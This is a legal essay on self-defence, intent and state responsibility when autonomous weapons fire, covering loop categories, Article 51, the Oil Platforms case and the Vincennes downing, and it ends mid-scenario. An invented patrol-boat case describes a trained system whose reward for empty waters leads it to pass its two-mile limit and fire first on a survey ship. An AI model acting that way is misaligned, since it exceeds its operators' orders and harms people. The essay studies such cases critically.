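# Telling defence from aggression when autonomous systems fight: self-defence claims, intent and the verification of ceasefires

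## What does it mean for an autonomous system to act in self-defence?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Navies and armies have used such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles and rockets, and militaries and arms companies are now working on boats, underwater vehicles and drones with the same ability. When one of these weapons fires on another state's forces, its owner may claim self-defence, and the other side may call it an attack. The distinction matters because a state that suffers an armed attack may lawfully use force in return. During a ceasefire, it also matters for judging whether the truce has collapsed or a machine has malfunctioned.

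Governments argued over claims of self-defence long before autonomous weapons existed, but there was usually a person to ask, such as the captain who gave the order or the minister above him. With an autonomous weapon, there may be nobody who decided to fire that particular shot, and there is no agreed procedure for working out what it was for.

### How much the human does

The definition above comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American forces. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for the US Congress, no definition is agreed internationally, and the American categories depend mainly on the operator's role and much less on how sophisticated the technology is. Many military drones fall outside the definition because a remote pilot picks the targets. Some autonomous weapons contain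 no artificial intelligence, as the Turkish outlet Anews noted in November 2026.

People in the field usually sort weapons by the human's place in a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, the weapon may find, track and rank targets, but an operator must choose the target, or a specific group of targets such as one flotilla, before the weapon engages. The Department of Defense calls this semi-autonomous. With a human on the loop, the weapon engages on its own while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the operator's last real decision is to switch the weapon on.

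A warship's close-in gun, such as the American Phalanx or the Dutch Goalkeeper, is the standard example of a defensive autonomous weapon. Its sensors pick up an approaching object, its software compares the object with a stored library of target characteristics, and the gun may fire only if the two match. Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, prefers to say that such weapons "detect" their targets, because people chose the criteria beforehand. She puts these guns, along with Israel's Iron Dome rocket-defence system, in the fully autonomous class, where no operator can correct a failure quickly enough. Under the American definitions, the same gun would be in the supervised class if a crew member had a working override. The disagreement is over how much that override is worth when a missile is seconds away.

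The degree of control can also change while the hardware stays the same. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) gives the example of the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril. The company says the drone can carry out a whole mission with only human supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each engagement. A policy change alone could remove that requirement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes revised US targeting doctrine under which AI would start actions and people would monitor them, whereas today a person starts them. The Pentagon replied that a human stays in the loop for critical decisions. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive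 within 90 days, so the categories here are those of the 2023 text.

Under that text, autonomous weapons normally need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The Department of Defense waives this requirement for supervised systems that intercept sudden or massed attacks on crewed bases, ships and vehicles, and for supervised systems that protect deployed uncrewed ones, provided that the targets are equipment and not people. "Defensive" is thus an administrative label that officials attach before the weapon is used against any opponent. The label describes what the weapon is for, and whether a given shot was defensive is a separate legal question.

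### Whether to fight, and how

Two bodies of law apply, and they cover different questions. *Jus ad bellum* governs when a state may resort to force. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. Article 51 preserves their right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and customary law requires the response to be necessary and proportionate. The International Court of Justice counts only a grave use of force as an armed attack.

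International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight. They must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions, and these duties bind the aggressor and the victim equally. A state that invades its neighbour but bombs only barracks may comply with IHL while violating the UN Charter, and the neighbour, though entitled to defend itself, may commit a war crime if it shells a town.

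The law of self-defence and IHL both use the word "proportionality", but in different senses. Cole, Drew and colleagues (2009), in the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement*, a guide to the orders that tell forces when they may use force, warn readers not to confuse the two. In self-defence, proportionate force is no more than the defender needs to deal with the attack. Under IHL, an attack is disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. If a state answered a single stray drone by destroying an entire naval base with no civilians nearby, the IHL test might raise no difficulty, but the self-defence test almost certainly would.

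All of this law already applies to autonomous weapons. States have not agreed on any binding rules specific to them. Anews reported that a review conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 with two more years of expert talks planned, and left open whether the result will be binding. Kleczkowska finds no ground in existing law for barring autonomous weapons from self-defence in advance. In her view, legality depends mostly on how people programmed the weapon and whether they activated it in the right circumstances. She makes an exception for strikes against attacks that have not yet begun, because she thinks the concept of self-defence against such attacks is too vague and the weapons are too unpredictable.

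### Who is defending whom

"Self-defence" covers both a sailor shooting back at a man with a rifle and a government going to war. The handbook by Cole and colleagues separates these by level. Individual self-defence is a person's right to protect themselves against an actual or imminent attack. Unit self-defence allows a commander to protect a ship, an aircraft or a platoon, and other units of the same nation, against an attack or the threat of an imminent one. Rules of engagement call these a "hostile act" and "hostile intent". National self-defence is the state's right under Article 51, and only the highest levels of government can decide to invoke it. The handbook covers the protection of people outside the force under a separate heading.

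The right to respond to nearly the same danger can depend on the level of self-defence. Captain Stu Waters of the Royal Australian Navy imagines a corporal in Afghanistan who has already been fired on once from a truck that is now driving back at him. The corporal may shoot, regardless of his rules of engagement. Waters then imagines a frigate captain who has watched a jet's first missile miss and sees the jet turn for another run. Under Australian doctrine, the captain has to know whether his rules of engagement have restricted his right of unit self-defence. An American captain would have both a right and an obligation to defend the ship.

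Lawyers also dispute where the unit's right comes from. Yoram Dinstein, a leading scholar of the law of war, holds that it is national self-defence on a small scale, because whatever a soldier does in that capacity is the act of the state. Trumbull, in *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force*, argues instead for a separate right in customary law. States must report acts of national self-defence to the Security Council, and Trumbull points to American standing rules that treat the two rights as distinct. The Court's high threshold for an armed attack also matters, because if a unit could rely only on Article 51, a crew under a minor attack might strictly have no right to respond, which hardly any navy would accept. Trumbull's view seems to fit military practice better, though Dinstein's point that the state is responsible for the soldier's acts holds under either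 view.

An autonomous weapon makes these levels harder to tell apart. It reacts on the scale of a unit, and faster than any crew, but no commander on the spot has judged the threat. If it sinks a foreign warship, the other government may well see an act of national policy. Whether a vessel with nobody aboard has any right of unit self-defence is a separate question. The more basic difficulty is that the legal tests at all three levels presuppose that somebody believed an attack was coming.

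### Four places to look for intent

Someone who asks whether an autonomous weapon "meant" to attack could be asking about several things. One is the state's policy, the purposes for which the government is prepared to use force. Another is the commander's order, which sends a particular weapon to a particular place with a task and some limits. A third is the rules or training that designers gave the system beforehand, meaning the firing conditions that programmers wrote or, in a system that learns, the examples and scoring that shaped its responses. A fourth is the system's own goal-directed behaviour, meaning the outcome it keeps steering towards when circumstances change. A boat that repeatedly alters course to keep a ship within range behaves as though its goal were to hit that ship, and an observer can describe it that way without supposing that the boat has a mind.

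Kleczkowska would not treat the weapon's behaviour separately, because she holds that people settle what matters during development and deployment, and that whatever the weapon does afterwards is purely the consequence of their choices. That is a fair description of a gun with a fixed target library. It fits a trained system less well, because the designers choose the data and the scoring and then have to test the system to find out what they have produced. Kleczkowska accepts that designers cannot foresee every condition in which the weapon will work. One possible result is what the Department of Defense calls an "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target.

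An invented case shows how much the four can differ. A government announces that its patrol boats will fire only on vessels that attack them. An admiral orders one uncrewed boat to keep foreign craft at least two miles from a gas platform. The designers trained that boat in simulation, where it scored points for every minute that the waters round the platform stayed empty. At sea, the boat travels well past the two-mile line and fires on a foreign survey ship that is still approaching, because attacking early kept the waters empty longest in training.

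The policy in this case was defensive. The order was to keep others out, which might or might not involve force. Training rewarded keeping the water empty, regardless of who had attacked whom. To anyone on the deck of the survey ship, the resulting behaviour looked like hunting. The government can cite its policy in good faith, but that won't persuade the crew, who saw only the behaviour.

### Two fleets meet

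In the patrol-boat case, the problem lies within one state, where the parts of the chain did not match. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has devised a scenario in which a problem is much harder to find. States A and B each have a fleet of armed autonomous underwater vehicles. Each state built and trained its fleet in isolation from the other, and tested it under what it believed were reasonable operational conditions. Neither expected its vehicles to meet another uncrewed system, but the two fleets encounter each other.

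1. A's vehicles detect B's just outside A's territorial sea, the belt of coastal water over which A is sovereign. They move slowly closer and use active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and picks up the echoes, to collect information about the other vehicles' electronic signatures and weapons.
2. B trained its vehicles to jam any adversary's active sonar. They do so, flooding the water with noise that masks the echoes.
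3. A trained its vehicles to treat acoustic jamming as hostile and to fire warning shots near the source. They fire, and hit nothing.
4. B built its vehicles to defend themselves against any object that shoots in their direction. They launch missiles at each of A's vehicles and sink them.

Each step is defensive under the rules of the side that takes it. A coastal state has good reason to find out what is waiting off its shore. A vehicle that blocks a stranger's sonar is protecting information about itself and does no physical damage. A warning shot is milder than an aimed one, and returning fire is one of the most familiar forms of self-defence. The escalation comes from how the two sets of rules interact, and neither design team had seen the other's rules.

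Either state could be called the aggressor. State B did all the sinking and alone fired to destroy, but its vehicles held their fire until shots came towards them. State A fired first, though to miss, and its vehicles closed the distance in waters where B's had an equal right to be. The blame shifts towards B if the jamming was the first hostile step, and towards A if it was the sonar, although navies routinely gather one another's signatures in peacetime. The legal verdict depends largely on whether the two states should have foreseen such a meeting, which is a question about the people who designed and tested the vehicles months or years earlier.

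Looking for intent in the four places does not settle it either. Suppose both governments wanted only to protect their own waters and vessels, and no commander ordered an attack. Suppose also that the designers on each side wrote rules a cautious navy might approve, and the vehicles behaved as they had been trained to. With the patrol boat, an investigator could at least point to the scoring scheme. Here, A's government can truthfully report that it fired only warning shots and lost its vehicles to missiles, and B's can truthfully report that it launched no missile until A had opened fire.

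## Does the law of self-defence depend on what the attacker intended?

### Whose act it was

When State B's underwater vehicles sink State A's, A has a legal complaint against B only if the sinking counts as B's own act, which lawyers call the question of attribution. Under the 2001 rules of the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, a state commits an international wrong when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Armed forces are an organ of the state, so what they do in that role is the state's act, even when they exceed their orders. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, applies this rule to AI unchanged. If a navy or an intelligence agency deploys a system, the deployment is automatically the state's conduct.

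Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that a commander has to authorise the use of any weapon, and that the state is always responsible through that commander. A few scholars have denied that a state is responsible for a fully autonomous machine that it does not directly and effectively control. Pacholska also considers weapons that could change their own rules of operation beyond a preset framework, which did not exist when she wrote. She suggests that it might be fairer to treat these as agents of the state, similar to state organs. A state already answers for soldiers who disobey, so under her proposal it could hardly argue that its machine had exceeded its instructions. Her article is about attacks on civilians under IHL, but the same rules of attribution apply to the use of force.

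### Three kinds of intent

Attributing an act to a state does not settle whether the act was unlawful. Some rules of international law hold a state responsible only if it acted intentionally or negligently, which lawyers call subjective responsibility. Other rules hold it responsible for a prohibited act whatever its state of mind, which is objective responsibility. The Commission laid down no general preference, so the answer depends on the particular rule, and the wording of Article 2(4) does not indicate which kind of responsibility applies.

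Most writers on the use of force think that Article 2(4) requires intent. Buchan distinguishes three kinds of intent this could mean. Specific intent is the intention to hit a particular target in another state. Hostile intent is the intention to use force against a particular state, whatever is hit there. ("Hostile intent" has a different meaning in rules of engagement.) General intent is the intention to use force at all, wherever the damage occurs.

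Suppose State A has a faulty armed drone and no lawful ground for using force. The table shows whether A has breached Article 2(4) against the state where the missile lands.

| A's plan and the malfunction | Specific intent required | Hostile intent required | General intent required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sends the drone to destroy a radar station in State B, and it destroys a grain silo in B | No breach | Breach | Breach |
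| A sends it to destroy the same radar station, and it strays over a border and destroys a silo in State C | No breach | No breach | Breach |
| A sends it only to photograph the radar station, and a fault releases its missile into B | No breach | No breach | No breach |

In the bottom row, a missile that A built, armed and flew over B may have killed people there, yet A has not broken the prohibition on force under any version of the intent requirement. This result is the main reason the dispute matters for autonomous weapons.

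### The case for requiring intent

Scholars who have studied the question closely, including Olivier Corten, Christian Henderson and Erin Pobjie, mostly conclude that the law of self-defence does depend on whether the attacker had hostile intent. Buchan sets out their arguments and rejects them.

One argument for requiring intent draws on the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war "as an instrument of national policy". Using war this way is deliberate, so if Article 2(4) of the UN Charter continues the Pact, it presumably also requires intent. Buchan replies that the Charter's drafters chose the wider word "force" and banned it in any manner inconsistent with the UN's purposes, so the Pact is a poor guide to the Charter.

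Two further arguments that a use of force must be intentional rely on analogy. International law forbids states to coerce one another in matters that each is entitled to decide for itself, and Henderson thinks "unintentional coercion" is close to a contradiction. If the use of force is a special case of such intervention, it must be intentional too. Pobjie draws a similar inference from threats, because a threat of force requires intent and Article 2(4) bans threats and uses of force in the same sentence. Buchan accepts that coercion and threats require intent, but he doesn't think it follows that force does. He says the ban on intervention is about coercion and the ban on force is about violence, and a state can do violence to another without trying to make it do anything. This seems right, because a stray missile does the kind of damage that the ban on force exists to prevent, even though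 it coerces nobody.

The remaining argument is from what states have said and done, and it rests largely on one incident in Belgrade.

### Effects and their causes

Buchan considers Article 2(4) a rule of objective responsibility. Cyber operations often spread further than planned, and many governments have published statements on how international law applies to them. Buchan reports that none of these statements makes intent or negligence a condition of a breach. Australia and New Zealand refer to effects that are "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union refers to expected effects. The United States has listed intent as one factor among several. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) describes the same movement towards effects and foreseeability, and predicts that AI will speed it up because the mental states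 behind an opaque system are hard to establish.

He also argues, on practical grounds, that requiring fault would leave gaps in the law where autonomous systems are most likely to go wrong. For example, a warship's air-defence system might mistake one state's aircraft for another's, or a program meant only to guard a network might malfunction and attack someone else's network. The victim would also have to prove what a foreign government had in mind, which it can seldom do.

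This evidence is limited because the statements concern cyber operations, and a government that doesn't mention intent has not necessarily rejected it as a requirement. Buchan also argues against the intent requirement by citing the Charter's drafters, who spoke of an "absolute all-inclusive prohibition". This is weak support, because earlier in the same article he declines to follow other scholars who use that phrase to argue that even trivial force breaches Article 2(4).

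Buchan requires causation, so that objective responsibility does not make a state liable for every accident. The state's conduct must first be a factual cause: the harm would not have happened without it. For a deployed weapon this is nearly always true. The test fails when several states independently attack the same network and any one attack would have disabled it, because each can say that the damage would have happened anyway. The conduct must also be a legal cause, with a link to the harm close enough to make responsibility fair. Norway looks for a direct link, but that standard excludes knock-on effects. The United States asks for a "proximate" link, which Buchan finds too vague. He prefers to ask whether a reasonable state in the same position would have foreseen the force in the ordinary course of events.

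Buchan considers three cases. In the first, a surveillance drone crashes in a storm and causes damage in the state below. Its owner is responsible if forecasters had predicted the storm, but not if the weather was freakish. In the second, an outsider tricks a drone into misidentifying its target. If the drone had passed thorough tests and resisted such tricks on earlier missions, the outsider's act breaks the chain of causation. If the owner had skimped on testing, the owner is responsible. A state that tricks the drone is also responsible, because it should have known what would follow. In the third, a program sent to copy a foreign network's data learns to delete the data instead. Buchan would hold the sender responsible if it released the program without being reasonably confident of how it would behave.

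This gives a partial answer in the case of the two fleets. Neither state had tested its vehicles against other uncrewed craft. If a reasonable navy would have expected such a meeting, each state is responsible for what its vehicles did. But B's missiles destroyed a fleet, while A's warning shots hit nothing. Buchan counts only harmful effects as force, so A's shots would probably amount to no more than a threat.

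Buchan denies that foreseeability is the same test as negligence. He argues that a state is responsible for harm it should have foreseen, even if it took every reasonable precaution. In his example, a state plants malware in a nuclear plant's isolated network, and is liable when a technician accidentally releases it onto the internet, however carefully the state tried to contain it. But in most of his other cases, the outcome depends on whether the state trained and tested its system properly, which is much the same question a court would ask about negligence. He also doesn't say how likely a failure must be to count as foreseeable. If trials show that a drone misidentifies one target in ten thousand, its owner can expect a mistake eventually but has no reason to expect one on any given flight. A large fleet would make such mistakes regularly, and it is unclear whether they would be foreseeable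 under his test.

### The embassy in Belgrade

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing several Chinese nationals and injuring many others. The embassy had moved in 1996, but when the CIA reviewed the map in 1997 and again in 1998, it did not correct the location, and the map was later used for the strike.

The United States intended to use force against Yugoslavia, not China. If Article 2(4) requires hostile intent, there was no breach against China, but there was one if a general intent to use force is enough. There was also a breach on Buchan's test, because any reasonable state would have known where a foreign embassy had been for the past three years.

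China protested at the Security Council about a gross violation of its sovereignty and of the treaties on diplomatic relations, but did not accuse the United States of breaching the ban on force. Scholars who favour a hostile-intent requirement take this as a sign that China saw no breach, since nobody had meant to attack it. Buchan points to other remarks in the same debate. China said that its embassy had been "attacked" and that the incident broke international law "whether deliberate or not". Russia and Iraq both said that the bombing violated the UN Charter. He concludes that these states were probably applying objective responsibility.

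The record of the Belgrade incident doesn't establish Buchan's view. Russia and Iraq may have had in mind the whole air campaign, which the Security Council had never authorised. China's phrase rules out the defence that the bombing was unintended, but it is equally consistent with a charge of negligence, which the uncorrected map would have supported. Buchan mentions negligence as a possible reading and finds some support for it elsewhere. When Cameroon accused Nigeria of sending troops into the disputed Bakassi peninsula, Nigeria pleaded an "honest belief" that the land was its own or, failing that, a "reasonable mistake". The International Court of Justice decided the case in 2002 without ruling on the plea. The Belgrade incident also gives the majority view only weak support, because that support depends on what China left unsaid.

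### Must an armed attack be aimed at someone?

A breach of Article 2(4) of the UN Charter does not by itself entitle the victim to fight back, because the International Court of Justice distinguished armed attacks from less grave uses of force in Nicaragua v. United States (1986). The United States rejects the distinction and treats any unlawful force as an armed attack. An intent requirement would have harsher consequences in the law of self-defence, because a state under fire from another state's malfunctioning drones would have no right to defend itself against them and could not find this out until the firing had stopped.

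Katie Johnston, writing in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), argues that the right of self-defence does not depend on the attacker's intent. In her account, how or why anyone decides to use force is irrelevant under the law on resort to force. An armed attack is defined by its scale and effects, with no element of fault or intention. It therefore makes no difference whether a human or a machine started the attack, or whether either was mistaken. She expects the rules of attribution to settle many of the hard cases, and thinks it would be wrong to change the definition of armed attack in advance.

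The main obstacle to this view is a passage in the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Oil Platforms (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2003). The case arose from the war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s, when merchant ships in the Persian Gulf came under attack and both sides laid mines. In October 1987, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later, American warships destroyed Iranian oil platforms. They destroyed more in April 1988, after the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine. The United States claimed self-defence both times.

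The Court held that the United States had to prove an Iranian armed attack and had failed to, since the evidence did not establish that Iran had fired the missile or laid the mine that the frigate struck. It then assumed, for argument's sake, that Iran was behind the missile and the other incidents before the first American strike. The Court found that the missile, allegedly fired from more than 100 kilometres away, "could not have been aimed at the specific vessel" and had simply been programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters. It found no evidence that an Iranian ship accused of laying mines had aimed them specifically at the United States. Nor did it find proof that the mine struck by another American-flagged tanker, the *Bridgeton*, was laid with the "specific intention" of damaging her or any other American ship. The Court added that even taken together, these incidents did not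 amount to an armed attack on the United States.

Read literally, the passage requires an attacker to have aimed at the state that claims self-defence. That requirement would be awkward to apply to any weapon that finds its own target. According to the American evidence, a missile of the suspected type flew straight until it neared its objective, then locked on to a target up to 12 degrees either side of its course. A mine is even less selective. If a government released a hundred armed drones with orders to sink whatever ships they found in a strait, it would not have aimed at any particular country, and on this reading none of the countries that lost ships could claim to have suffered an armed attack.

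A narrower reading is more plausible. The Court was considering a few scattered incidents during a war between other states, and one of its reasons was that a damaged ship, though American-owned, did not fly the American flag. It seems to have been asking whether the United States was the victim and whether the incidents together were grave enough to justify self-defence. It required the United States to prove that it had been attacked, that Iran was responsible and that the attacks were sufficiently grave, but did not list Iranian intent among the things to be proved. It also left open the possibility that the mining of a single warship could justify self-defence. Johnston's view fits this part of the judgment well. But the judgment still contains the remarks about aim, and a government whose drones had hit the wrong ship would quote them.

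Even if intent is not part of the definition of an armed attack, it can still matter, because force in self-defence must be necessary. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, explains that once an attack has ended and no other is reasonably foreseeable, force becomes an unlawful reprisal unless it follows within a reasonable time. If the attack was part of a continuing campaign, the victim may act to prevent the next one. Suppose a drone sinks a patrol vessel, and the drone's owner immediately admits a software fault and grounds the rest of the fleet. The sinking may still have been an armed attack, but the case for using force in response is much weaker if the victim has good reason to believe the explanation.

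### When an attack begins

A state may shoot down a missile in flight before it does any damage, because the attack has already begun. Roscini distinguishes this from two situations in which the attack has not started. If an attack is imminent, several scholars allow force in anticipation, though others deny that customary law does. If an attack is merely possible, neither the text of Article 51 nor the general practice of states offers any basis for force. He thinks those who accept anticipatory self-defence should interpret imminence very strictly, requiring that the attack be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else.

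With a crewed ship or aircraft, the order to fire usually marks the change from preparation to attack. An autonomous weapon passes through several stages, and there is no settled rule for deciding at which stage the attack begins.

1. Deployment puts the weapon within reach of a possible target. Buchan argues that sending an armed system into another state's territory is not yet a use of force, though it may be an unlawful threat.
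2. Activation may be the last thing a human does. If someone switches on a drone that will fly to a city and bomb it without further orders, the act is hard to distinguish from launching a missile. But a warship's close-in gun can also be active for weeks without firing at anybody.
3. Target selection turns a general readiness into a danger to one ship or aircraft. It happens inside the software, where the ship's crew can't see it, and may come a fraction of a second before the shot.
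4. Launch is the clearest sign that an attack has begun and leaves the least time to respond.

Activation seems the right place to draw the line only if the weapon's instructions lead to an attack whatever the other side does. A weapon that fires only under certain conditions is closer to a sentry with orders, and most people would not say that a sentry attacks everyone within range. A strict imminence requirement supports the same distinction, because an attack is not unavoidable if the operator can still recall the weapon or the target can stay safe by turning back. However, the threatened state can apply this distinction only if it knows the weapon's instructions, which an adversary is unlikely to disclose.

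Some scholars would relax the time limit instead. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard (2022) argue that "embodied" AI, meaning AI built into a physical machine, is a reason to rethink imminence. They would recalibrate the requirement of necessity so that a state could lawfully act against an armed attack that is not yet imminent, and they argue that the technology lessens some of the usual objections to pre-emption. The concern about time has some merit, because if an attack takes less than a second from selection to impact, a defender who waits for certainty may have no defence left.

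The objection is that this would license preventive war. An attack that isn't imminent is, in Roscini's terms, merely possible, and a machine's greater capability isn't evidence that the attack will happen. Both sides could also use the relaxed rule. If A may strike B's fleet because B's vehicles could attack too quickly to stop, B may strike A's fleet for the same reason, and each has a motive to go first. In *Retaliatory sovereignty*, a study of Israel and Iran, Iruobe and Uhumuavbi (2026) observe that claims of self-defence already rely increasingly on predictive risk assessments and algorithmic threat identification, which strain the limits of Article 51 on both timing and evidence. The objection seems decisive against relaxing the rule generally. The problem of speed remains, but a state can also address it by keeping its ships further away or by shooting down what has already been launched.

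### Fighting for the right reason

In just war theory, the moral tradition from which much of this law descends, a state needs a "right intention" as well as a just cause. It must fight for the sake of that cause and not use it as a pretext, a requirement that the law mostly leaves out. Right intention concerns motive as well as aim. Two governments may both intend to invade the same neighbour, one to stop attacks across its border and the other to take an oilfield, using those attacks as an excuse. When a machine starts the fighting, it is unclear whose reasons count. The weapon has firing conditions or a trained objective but no further purpose in pursuing them, so it can't act on a pretext or in good faith. The people who do have purposes may have set those conditions years earlier, with no particular war in mind. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and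 political wisdom*, considers AI in decisions to go to war under another requirement of the tradition, a reasonable prospect of success. A machine can at least estimate that prospect, but right intention has to come from the government. If an automatic exchange of fire has already begun, the government may have to decide what it is fighting for after its weapons have started.

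## Is a state responsible when its system answers an attack that was not happening?

A government that did not want a war may discover, after its weapons have fired, that nobody was attacking it. Lawyers call this a mistake of fact, and they disagree about whether it excuses the use of force. The answer depends largely on the standard of care, meaning how much effort a state must make to get the facts right before it fires. Neither the UN Charter nor the International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility set one. Few scholars have written about mistakes of fact in the use of force, and Ashley Deeks, who devised the scenario of the two underwater fleets, found nobody who had applied the concept to autonomous systems.

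### How careful must a state be?

Under strict liability, a state that uses force against an attack that was not happening has broken the law, however careful it was. Read literally, the words "if an armed attack occurs" in Article 51 give no right to a state that only believes it is under attack. The International Court of Justice's judgment in *Oil Platforms* also supports this reading. As Roscini notes, the Court called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective" and left states no discretion in judging it. But claiming discretion is different from admitting an honest error. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752*, a commentary on the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down in January 2020, also argues for strict liability.

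Marko Milanovic, a scholar who has studied the question closely, tentatively prefers a narrow defence of honest and objectively reasonable mistake. The state must have believed that it was under attack, and a sensible state with the same information would probably have believed it too. A negligent or reckless mistake would not qualify. Milanovic would also limit the defence to cases where the danger leaves no time to deliberate. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, has a similar test in its commentary on Rule 71. A state must reasonably determine that an armed attack has occurred or is about to, and others should judge that determination only by the information available at the time.

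Deeks also thinks the most likely standard is good faith and objective reasonableness. Before letting a machine start using force, she argues, a reasonable state would train the system on enough good data, test it during development and again under realistic conditions, and review whether it could comply with IHL. She adds that the state should go further by insisting on very high confidence in the system's performance, having friendly hackers try to break into it, and running it against a rival system belonging to the state or an ally. If governments think this is more than reasonableness requires, she proposes a higher standard called "abundance of caution", which no existing rule requires.

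Milanovic argues for leniency because there is so little time to decide. A captain with a jet closing in has a few minutes at best, but the people who built an autonomous weapon had years. If legal responsibility depends on their choices, lack of time can't excuse a mistaken shot. This supports Deeks's extra checks and casts doubt on whether Milanovic's defence should cover such weapons at all. A government could reply that the weapon is replacing a captain in the same emergency, but the government chose to put it there.

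### The *Vincennes* and the airliner

Much of what governments have said about mistaken self-defence concerns Iran Air Flight 655, which the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down on 3 July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf that morning when the airliner, an Airbus on a scheduled service to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. The ship's crew misread their computer data on the airliner's height, speed and bearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, and took it for an F-14 fighter descending to attack. Captain Will C. Rogers III ordered the launch of two missiles, which destroyed the airliner nine miles away and killed all 290 people aboard.

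The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missile control, and magnetic tapes stored the signals it received and processed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*, ABC News learned before the official findings came out that Aegis had worked well and that the ship's own records instead showed a slower aircraft that was climbing. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, a less authoritative account than the official ones, puts the take-off at 10:17 and describes an aircraft that transmitted the same identification code throughout.

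Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first gave the public an account close to what the crew had believed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty then led the Navy's investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's account with the investigation's.

| | Crowe's first account | Fogarty's findings |
|---|---|---|
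| Speed | More than 500 mph | Between 400 and 475 mph |
| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside the normal air corridor | Inside the corridor |

The facts that could have saved the airliner were on board the ship, but they did not reach the captain. Crowe later explained that Rogers thought he needed clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, and never received it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. This reverses what a claim of self-defence requires. A state needs grounds for believing that an attack is coming, and it can't treat an aircraft as hostile just because nobody has proved otherwise.

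Crowe and Frank Carlucci, the Defense Secretary, denied that the crew had been negligent and said that nobody would be disciplined. A memorandum approving the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) even called for an administrative censure to be withdrawn. But Carlucci promised to modify the displays that show crews critical information about approaching targets, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports. That came close to conceding that the sailors' stress did not fully explain the downing and that the designers had some part in it.

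The first reports from Washington described the shooting as self-defence against hostile aircraft. About 12 hours later the Pentagon admitted that the ship had hit an airliner, according to *Introduction* (2017), which opens a set of legal essays on the case. The United States still claimed self-defence in letters to the Security Council, saying that the ship had fired at what it believed to be a hostile military aircraft after repeated warnings went unanswered. *The Bill Comes Due on Iran Air 655* (1989), in the Los Angeles Times, complains that a year later the United States still spoke of a "lawful act of self-defense" and accepted no legal liability. It did offer to compensate the families.

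Iran called the shooting a massacre. It asked the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, to condemn the United States, recognise an international crime and call for compensation. The Council did none of these things in its three decisions, which ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992) reproduces. It deplored the use of weapons against civil aircraft, and in March 1989 it spoke of "errors in identification" that had led to an "accidental destruction". Two months later Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and in its pleadings it stressed that the airliner had been in Iranian airspace. The United States disputed the Court's jurisdiction, and the two governments settled in 1996, so the Court never ruled on the mistake. The written arguments are in the Court's *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident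 of 3 July 1988* (2000).

Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Argentina and Brazil seemed to agree with the United States that a state might not be responsible for acting on a mistaken belief that an armed attack was under way. This is probably the best evidence that states accept a defence of reasonable mistake, but it comes from a single incident, and most of these governments were American allies.

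*A Comprehensive Analysis of Legal Issues*, a study of the court case, interprets both the American and the ICAO inquiries as finding that the mistake was reasonable. Whether it was reasonable depends on whose knowledge counts. Rogers acted on what his subordinates told him, but the United States owned the computers that held the correct data and had trained the sailors who misread it. The Tallinn test refers to the information "available" at the time but does not specify to whom. With an autonomous weapon, the gap between what the ship's computers held and what the captain knew mostly disappears, because the sensors feed the same software that decides to fire. The weapon's owner could hardly plead that the right reading was on board but never reached the decision-maker, and would instead have to defend how the software interpreted the data.

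### A weapon with a fault

Deeks's first case resembles the *Vincennes* incident, except that the vessels have no crew. State A keeps a fleet of armed underwater vehicles at sea indefinitely, with instructions to launch missiles at the source of any attack or imminent attack. The fleet has passed the military's standard tests, including trials under realistic conditions. Two warships of State B then cross A's territorial sea in innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to pass through peacefully. The vehicles malfunction, classify the crossing as an imminent attack and sink both ships.

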